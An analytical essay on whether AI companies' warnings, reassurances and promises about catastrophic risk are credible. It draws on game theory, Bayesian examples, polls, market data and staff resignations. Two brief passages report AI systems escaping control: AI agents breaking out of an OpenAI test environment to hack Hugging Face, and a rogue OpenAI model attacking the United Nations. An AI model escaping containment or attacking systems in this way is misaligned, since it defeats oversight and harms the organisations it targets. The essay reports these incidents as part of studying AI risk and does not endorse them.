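# Can AI companies be believed and trusted on catastrophic risk?

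## What the companies sell, what they say about catastrophe, and what credibility means

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are the most capable available or close to it, and several of their leaders have said for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass deaths, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. In May 2023 the chief executives of three of these companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have kept building more capable models and competing to sell them.

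Much of what outsiders know about catastrophic risk from AI comes from these companies. Their staff see new systems months before anyone else, and they have a financial stake in what other people conclude. A legislator drafting a safety law has to decide how far to believe them, and faces the same difficulty whether a company is warning, reassuring or making a promise.

### Five companies and what their leaders have said

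OpenAI makes ChatGPT and earns its money from subscriptions, fees that developers and businesses pay to use its models, and lately some advertising. Altman's tone has changed over the years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, collected company leaders' public statements up to November 2025. Its list for Altman starts with a 2015 remark that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" and ends with a 2025 essay in which he expected the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". OpenAI's corporate language stayed darker, and in November 2025 the company still called the risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "potentially catastrophic". The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI predicted that AI systems could design and train their own successors with little human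 involvement by March 2028, which the company treats as a goal.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company sells its Claude models mainly to businesses and programmers. Its leaders have warned about catastrophe more consistently than those of any other AI company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two or three years. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a warning that superhuman AI could cause civilization-level damage.

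Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google makes most of its money from advertising, and it also rents out computing power and sells subscriptions to its Gemini models. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has likened AI to nuclear energy and asked governments to take its risks as seriously as climate change. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to whom Hassabis reports, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out".

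Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and its other services, and it uses AI to choose what people see there. Its leaders have been the most dismissive of catastrophic risk among the five companies. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, called worries about extinction "complete B.S.", and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", though he thought the concern about bioweapons made sense. But in July 2026 Meta's new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in signing "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026).

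SpaceX's AI division, formerly the separate company xAI, makes the Grok chatbot and earns money from subscriptions, business customers and the social network X. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. Elon Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2024 he put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. In 2023, the year he founded xAI, he backed a call for a six-month halt to AI development (Dawn, 2026).

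OpenAI and Anthropic depend largely on automation, selling AI that does work employers would otherwise pay people to do. Google and Meta depend largely on engagement, turning users' time and attention into advertising revenue. The companies' leaders have recently moved closer together on catastrophic risk. On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind, but not Meta, publicly agreed that the industry needs to slow, or "pace", its development, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*.

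### Competence, honesty, and the will and power to act

Credibility is how far a company's statements deserve to be believed and its promises relied on. It consists of competence, honesty, and the will and power to act. A competent company has tests that would detect a danger and understands their results. An honest company reports what it believes, including what could hurt it. The will and power to act matter most for promises, because a company can make a promise sincerely and later be unable to keep it.

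A company can be sincere about catastrophic risk and still be wrong about it. Amodei and LeCun are both accomplished researchers, and each has held his position for years in front of colleagues who would notice if he were pretending. But they disagree about whether advanced AI could threaten human survival, so at least one of them is wrong, and his sincerity doesn't help anyone who relied on him. People who argue about whether AI executives "really believe" their warnings tend to overlook this. Nobody has a track record of predicting this kind of catastrophe, because it would be the first.

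At Google, someone can be honest about risk without having the power to decide what the company does. Even if Hassabis knows the systems well and says exactly what he thinks, his laboratory belongs to a corporation whose chief executive publicly worries more about missing out. An outsider who trusts Hassabis has learned little about what Google would do if caution became expensive.

Competition can also limit a company's power to keep its promises. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described industry leaders converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single laboratory could realistically slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would do better if all held back. If the companies face this dilemma, a promise to stop unilaterally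 is weak even if everyone at the company is honest. But the claim that they face it also gives the companies an excuse not to stop, so it needs some support beyond their word.

### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest, such as profit, could bias a judgment owed to others, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties has a conflict before hearing any evidence, but might still rule correctly. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose 1993 account became the standard one in medicine, explained that the rules are based on the person's situation rather than their motives because outsiders can seldom discern those motives, and often the person can't either.

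A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's judgment, but it doesn't show that the judgment is wrong. For example, the value of Amodei's shares doesn't affect whether AI could kill millions of people.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was expected to seek $100 billion from a stock market listing while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. It is hard to say whether this financial interest favours warning about catastrophe or staying quiet. A warning can make the product look impressive, because only a very powerful technology could endanger civilisation. Gary Marcus, an academic and long-standing critic of AI hype, told the news agency AFP that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". But warnings can also cost money, and world markets dipped on the Monday after four companies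 endorsed a possible pause.

The technology investor Gavin Baker took a third position. He wrote that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both can be true, and probably often are for intelligent people who have spent years inside a company. Amodei himself called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap" in the January essay, which Quartz read as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement. Acknowledging one's own conflict of interest is to a person's credit but does not remove it. Critics have interests too. Baker invests in the industry, and some of the executives who oppose new rules want cheap, freely downloadable models to compete with what the frontier companies sell.

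### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitments

Economists have a body of theory on how to judge statements from a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. They call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a speaker who knows the state of the world and a listener who does not. It finds that how much the speaker can convey by words alone depends on how far apart their interests are.

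A version of their standard example fits the case of AI. Suppose the true level of danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The public wants a response that matches the danger, and each party's loss grows with the square of the distance from the response it wants. The company wants a response larger than the danger warrants by an amount *b*, perhaps because strict rules would burden its smaller rivals. If the public believed the company's number, the company would inflate it. The public would learn to discount the number, the company would inflate it further, and precise numbers would become meaningless. Coarse messages can still be informative. When *b* is 0.1, the company can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The public answers "low" with a response of 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, and a company that knows the danger is 0.2 prefers 0.15, because 0.65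 overshoots even what it wants. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information, and the public does best to ignore the company. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants too small a response.

Costly signals get around the problem. A costly signal is an act that a sincere company would find worthwhile and an insincere one would not. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education. Suppose employers would pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1, but cannot tell them apart. Each unit of schooling costs the less able worker 1 and the able worker one half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the able worker gains by studying (2 minus 0.75 is more than 1) and the less able one does not (2 minus 1.5 is less than 1). Schooling then sorts the workers even if they learn nothing from it. The sorting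 depends on the difference in cost between the two types. An observer therefore learns nothing from an expensive gesture that a cynical company would find just as worthwhile as a sincere one.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by committing itself to a future action and giving up its freedom to choose otherwise, because others believe a promise when breaking it would hurt the party that made it or is impossible. A contract with a penalty clause is a common example. A company's announcement that it intends to be careful is closer to what game theorists call "cheap talk", because it leaves every option open.

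*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this literature to AI. It sorts costly signals into four kinds. A government or company ties its hands when it makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start and can't be recovered, such as money spent on testing before a release. Instalment costs are incurred over time, such as those of keeping outside inspectors on a company's premises year after year. Reducible costs are high at first but shrink if the signaller follows through. Early investment in models whose workings people can inspect might be an example.

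Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The CSET report treats the delay as a costly signal of restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. It gives less weight to OpenAI's long public account of GPT-4's risks, because the rush that ChatGPT had set off a few months earlier overshadowed it. Toner had a conflict of interest, since she sat on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, although one would have expected this to bias her toward OpenAI, not against it. The report's reading of Anthropic's delay is open to more doubt, because a company may also hold a product back when it is short of computing power or unsure of demand, and an outsider in 2022 could not easily have told the difference.

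A later episode offers clearer evidence. Dawn reported that in 2026 Anthropic told the US military it could not use Claude for surveillance inside the United States or for weapons that operate without human control, and that the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The refusal cost Anthropic business, and a company that cared only about revenue would have been less likely to make it. This is evidence that Anthropic will lose business over two specific uses of its models. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop training a profitable model it had come to think dangerous, because more money would be at stake and a competitor would be ready to take the business.

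Commitments in AI tend to be conditional. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development that would apply only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Schelling would have recognised this as reasonable bargaining, since a conditional promise can persuade others to join when an unconditional one would be exploited. But the promise binds nobody until the condition is met, and observers widely thought that nearly impossible any time soon.

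The offer that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 is better structured. They promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and to let them publish with only limited redactions. A company with something to hide would lose more by doing this than a company without, so the offer meets Spence's requirement, provided that the evaluators actually get this access and are free to say what they find.

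### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how much a company's warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose the listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If it is real, the company has a 90% chance of warning about it. If it isn't, the company still has a 20% chance of issuing the same warning, which is its false-warning rate.

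Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the company warns in 90 of those. It also warns in 180 of the 900 cases where there is no danger. Since 90 of the 270 warnings are true, a listener who hears one should put the probability of danger at 33%. In the table below, the listener's starting belief and the warning stay the same, and only the company's incentives change.

| The company's situation | False-warning rate | Belief after a warning |
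|---|---|---|
| Warnings neither pay nor hurt much | 0.2 | 33% |
| Warnings pay | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| Warnings hurt the company | 0.05 | 67% |

If a company profits from warning about a danger, its warning should raise a listener's estimate of that danger only slightly, from 10% to 12.5%. The warning is still weak evidence for the danger, as long as the company is at least a little more likely to warn when the danger is real. The profit motive alone therefore doesn't show that the danger is invented. The 0.9 reflects the company's competence. If its tests would miss the danger half the time, that figure is lower and its warning is less informative, however honest its staff.

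How much a second warning adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If a second company with the same rates as in the first row warned for entirely independent reasons, the listener's belief would rise from 33% to 69%. If both companies warn because they are courting the same investors, the second warning adds almost nothing. The joint statements of 2026 probably fall somewhere in between. SpaceX and Google earn their money differently from Anthropic, which makes the statements more credible, but all four companies could gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead.

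The same reasoning applies to reassurances. Suppose again that the chance of danger is 10%, and that a company says "this is safe" 95% of the time when it is. If the company would also say so 80% of the time when the danger was real, because it has to ship the product, its reassurance lowers a listener's estimate of the danger only to about 8.6%. If it would say so only 10% of the time when the danger was real, the estimate falls to about 1.2%. Reassurance usually helps the seller, so it is natural to assume the first case until a company gives some reason to assume the second.

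No one has measured these rates for any AI company, and most of the dispute over whether to trust the companies is ultimately about what the rates are.

### What the public believes

Most Americans have little confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that only 8% had "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence, 25% had "some", and 59% had "not too much" or "none". That last share was unchanged from August 2024, despite rapid AI progress and frequent warnings in between. Even more respondents, 67%, had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%.

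Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys on attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one, though negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. The middle answer in Pew's question is "some", so a headline could report 33% if it counts "some" as confidence, or 8% if it doesn't.

Surveys about the leaders show similar results. In a November 2026 survey by the same centre, 33% of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, less than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig, *Key finding*, 2026). A CNBC poll in August asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" 71% said they did not trust Zuckerberg, 70% Musk and 69% Altman (Wilkins, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, 2026). About three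 quarters did not trust Amodei, who has warned the most (The News International, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds*, 2026). His warnings have evidently not won him trust among the young, although he is less famous than the other three and some who chose "don't trust" may not have known who he was.

The US public sees both good and bad aims in AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of US adults said the companies were trying to encourage AI's use to "give themselves more power", and the same share said to replace human workers, but 71% said they were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advances.

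Many people distrust the leaders of AI companies but still fear the catastrophic risks those leaders describe. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September 2026, found that 74% trusted the leaders of AI companies "not so much" or not at all, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% of respondents must therefore have held both views. The poll also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

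## The view that the warnings serve the companies

Some people argue that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are good for business. They make one or more of four claims, often together: that talk of extinction advertises the product's power, attracts investment, diverts attention from the harm AI already does, and leads to rules only large, established companies can meet. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are much better supported than others.

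### Who makes which claim

The claim that the warnings are advertising appeared within a day of the 2023 statement on extinction. Griffin (2023), in *The real reason companies are warning that AI is as bad as nuclear war*, called the statement "something like a reverse marketing campaign", because most technology is marketed as changing people's lives, and the signatories warned that AI could end them. He also objected to the comparison with pandemics because it makes AI sound like a virus that mutates by itself, when the companies that signed are building it.

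The investment claim returned in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was boasting of a $30 trillion market as its chief executive, Amodei, called for restraint. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested a different financial motive, that a company might welcome a reason to spend less because a race that costs billions may not be the best sales pitch.

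The distraction claim has academic supporters. The editors of *Nature* told readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes to dispute. The fullest recent version is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril recalls that officials once used "AI risks" to mean proven problems such as discrimination. By September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks the companies gained from this because the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened their profits.

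Regulatory capture happens when regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, has repeatedly accused the frontier companies of attempting it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that when the two companies called for a slowdown, Sacks told them to go ahead. But he objected to their also wanting an approval process that would override product liability and a suspension of antitrust law, which he said they wanted "so you can form a cartel". Olson reported that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

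The investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere but still expects Amodei's proposals to help Anthropic, and he does not "want a few humans in control of intelligence". Karpf also believes that Amodei means what he writes, but complains that every proposal happens to benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to require all companies to do the testing Anthropic already does. The capture argument can therefore hold even if the companies are sincere. A company that has spent years on safety testing will tend to think testing is important, and it will also be the best prepared for a law that requires it.

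People with very different politics share this worry. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), in the conservative *Washington Examiner*, argued that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned that fear-driven rules could entrench the dominant firms, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale owns a stake in Anthropic and would presumably profit if that happened, which makes his warning more credible than most, though he also invests in other technology companies.

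### The comparison with tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss how to respond to the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. Kayser-Bril writes that other industries followed their example, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. In his account, AI companies found a new method with the same purpose, which is to talk about an enormous future harm that makes the present ones look small.

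The contrast is awkward for his argument. People discount the cigarette makers' denials because denial protected sales. By the same rule, a company that voluntarily warns that its product might kill everyone should gain some credibility, unless the warning also protects sales, which the comparison alone can't show. If a denial and an admission both count as proof of self-interest, nothing a company says could count against the theory.

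Kayser-Bril could make a better argument from the same comparison. Smokers who believed the evidence had a personal reason to quit, whereas people who believe that AI could end civilisation would be in just as much danger if they cancelled their subscriptions. A warning of extinction therefore drives away far fewer customers from an AI company than a warning of cancer would have driven away from a cigarette maker. The main risk to the AI company is that the warning leads to regulation.

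Technology companies do cast doubt on the evidence, as cigarette makers did, when accused of harming their customers. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 court case over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Zuckerberg also seems to have regarded talk of extinction as bad for business. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a December 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. According to the story, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

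Internal documents that came out in lawsuits showed what the cigarette companies had known. Comparable evidence about AI companies would show executives privately dismissing the danger they warn about, but the little that outsiders have heard suggests the opposite. An employee of one leading company told Obsolete that they had privately discussed the matter with nearly everyone relevant and that the concern was usually genuine. This is the account of one anonymous insider, who may have wanted to think well of colleagues.

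### Whether fear sells AI

The idea that machines might take over is older than the AI companies. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in a 1951 lecture that people should expect it at some stage. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall telling Sam Altman and Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Many of those who warn today have no shares to promote. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology, stayed in academia. Lina Khan, who fought the large technology companies as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent" in 2023.

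This disproves the strong version of the claim, that marketing departments invented the danger, but a company can still exploit a fear that is old and sincere. Looking at which companies give the warnings helps test this weaker version, because most companies selling AI would spread the fear if it helped sales.

When Obsolete reviewed the public statements of the largest technology companies' leaders in 2024, Musk was the only serving chief executive who had explicitly said that AI could threaten human existence. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that train most large models, has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone. He compared the technology to a microwave oven. In September 2026, after Amodei had asked for a slowdown, Huang's advice was "run as fast as you can",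 according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

The leaders who did warn grew more cheerful as their companies grew. Altman's essay of September 2024 didn't mention extinction. Amodei published a long essay on how wonderful AI could make the world in October 2024, a month before Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic. Obsolete attributes the change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators on large companies to sound reassuring.

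A defender of the advertising claim could reply that Nvidia and Microsoft are already famous, and that only a young company with an unproven product needs to frighten people into paying attention. That may describe OpenAI in its first years, but it fits 2026 badly. Altman and Amodei repeated their warnings that year, when their companies were at the height of their fame and a series of hacking incidents involving AI models had just given them another reason to warn people.

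### How markets reacted in September 2026

The figures below are for the Monday after the company leaders called for a slowdown. Those for the two sectors come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), and the others come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026).

| Share or index | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
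| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| SpaceX | −2% |
| S&P 500, technology sector | −1.67% |
| S&P 500, all companies | −0.5% |
| S&P 500, communication services sector (includes Alphabet and Meta) | +2.79% |
| Adobe | +5.3% |
| Autodesk | +7.8% |

At the same time, oil rose because of fighting in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise interest rates that week. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares until 2027, which was a separate problem for SoftBank. But oil and interest rates can't easily explain why Nvidia fell while Adobe and Autodesk rose. Investors had been selling shares in software companies for fear that AI would replace their products, and a belief that AI would now advance more slowly explains both movements.

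Share prices rose at some of the companies that spend the most on AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was up almost 2% that morning and Meta about 1.4%, while an index of chipmakers was down almost 6%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told her that in a slowdown the big buyers of chips would stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". The buyers' revenue could keep rising while their spending fell.

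These movements count against the simple idea that frightening talk raises AI share prices. They are consistent with Albergotti's suggestion that companies tired of an expensive race could profit from a truce. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two companies critics suspect most, had listed shares, so no public share price showed how the call affected them. And investors were reacting to the prospect of less spending on AI, which is different news from a claim that AI is dangerous.

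Stocks fell again two weeks later. Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, linked the drop to the war with Iran and to news that a rogue OpenAI model had attacked the United Nations. The AI news concerned an incident, not a warning, and the two causes again occurred on the same day.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read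 about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The rating for present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the 0.12 increase could be chance. Participants in the third experiment thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

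One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

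Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public communication about AI, report that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction is a poor way to distract people from those issues.

Reading five headlines once is very different from living through years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes herself concluded only that the long-term discussion is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The experiments also measured ordinary people's worries, whereas Kayser-Bril is talking about politicians, who have limited time and can pass only so many laws.

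His main example is weaker than he suggests. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules on software that screens job applicants and its requirement to label deepfakes, and legislators had added duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay many of the rules, but it cited competitiveness and unfinished technical standards. When Altman testified to the US Congress in 2023, he left out extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares complain, and listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns. He would have been unlikely to list these present harms if he were trying to distract legislators from them.

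### Whether safety rules would protect the leaders

The capture claim is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because the mechanism is simple. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and half for a start-up with $40 million. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small firms. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But exemptions don't help everyone. Olson noted that controls on AI could lead to restrictions on the cheap Chinese models that many American businesses use, and those businesses might then have to buy from the frontier companies.

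A slowdown preserves the leaders' position only if everyone joins it. The technology analyst Dan Ives told investors that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and others can use the time to catch up. Sacks's advice to slow down and ask for nothing in return would therefore hurt the two companies a good deal, whereas a joint slowdown with an antitrust waiver might hurt them little. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, so a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would ask for the waiver too. The request therefore doesn't show whether a company is sincere, and its lobbying on actual bills is better evidence.

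According to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *知名投资人警告：Anthropic CEO的AI监管设想存在缺陷* (2026), Gurley dislikes regulation because it is hard to design and easy for companies to capture, but he wants any regulator to have power over the companies and to answer for the results. He wrote that investigators found the regulator had grown too close to the company in both the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, and the Fukushima nuclear accident. He thinks a friendly outside evaluator with many ties to the AI companies would have the same flaw.

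### Why a company warns and whether the warning is true

In both of Gurley's examples, the companies had captured their regulators and the danger was real. The possibility of capture is therefore no reason to think AI is safe, although people often argue as if it were. Sacks accuses the companies of seeking a cartel, and in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he also suggested that the fears were overblown and "becoming a panic". He could be right about the cartel even if the fears are justified. Griffin called the extinction statement convenient for the companies but added that the danger was "very real indeed".

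Yudkowsky and Soares argue that to settle how a machine smarter than people would behave, one has to study the machines rather than debate executives' schemes. A company's motives also matter less once scientists outside it have examined the same evidence.

Motives matter more when deciding who should write and enforce the rules. Karpf would take Amodei's essay "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". He cites Khan, who pointed out in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

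## The view that the companies take risks they cannot be trusted to limit

Some of the companies' harshest critics believe the warnings that AI could kill everyone, and they think the people building it know this. They think people who know this and carry on should not decide how much risk the rest of the world runs. One of these critics taught many of the companies' researchers, and others worked at the companies until late summer 2026.

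### Bengio's letter

In an open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) asked the researchers he had trained to leave those companies. He began by saying that for a long time he had played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He now calls this "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on doing work he loved. He stopped when ChatGPT came out and he saw how far the technology had come.

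Bengio stood to lose his life's work, and the founder of an AI company stands to lose a fortune as well. If Bengio could mislead himself for years, an executive could do so more easily, and would sound completely sincere. But people who change their minds often describe their old view as a failing. Bengio may simply have been wrong about the timing, believing, as many of his colleagues did, that dangerous AI was decades away.

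He also has an interest in the outcome, because he runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that stays under human control. He told his readers that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and that it lacks time "and people like you".

Bengio complains that the chief executives act as if they couldn't stop, even though they talk as if they could. Altman had told the UN Security Council a week earlier that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio grants that the chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals, and that each company believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. He rejects that argument because he thinks no company is prepared to build such AI safely, and neither is the United States or China.

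### The resignations from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before announcing his resignation on 7 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026), his posts reached 100 million people. Within a month, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned.

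If Coxon is right about OpenAI, its reassurances are worth little, because the people giving them have not thought hard enough about the danger. If he is right about Anthropic, there is reason to believe its warnings but not its promises, because its staff see the danger and feel unable to stop. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

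Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time two senior people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger leads its research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both used their own names, whereas in 2024 Obsolete had only an anonymous insider's word that the fear inside the companies was genuine.

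Hubinger's guess is also close to the guesses that researchers outside Anthropic were making before the company had a product to sell. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about losing control of AI.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about ten days before Coxon's announcement. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of OpenAI's test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Benton thinks it was partly luck that nothing as bad had happened at Anthropic.

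He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, because he doubts that politicians will restrain the companies while outsiders can't see what goes on inside them. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, to report accidents and near misses, and to let outsiders check their safety frameworks against a minimum standard. METR does this kind of work, so it would benefit from these changes. He thinks humanity may not survive, but he would count it a gain merely to hold AI progress at its present pace.

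### Why a company that fears disaster would still hurry

Benton's explanation is competition, and he doesn't accuse his former colleagues of greed. A small example shows how competition could lead firms to take risks. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can either hurry or take care. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A careful firm facing a hurried one wins only 30% of the time. The chance of disaster is 10% if both firms hurry, 7.5% if one does and 5% if neither does, and each firm loses 200 in a disaster. The table shows one firm's expected winnings minus its expected loss from disaster.

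| | Rival hurries | Rival takes care |
|---|---|---|
| Firm hurries | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70 − 15 = 55 |
| Firm takes care | 30 − 15 = 15 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

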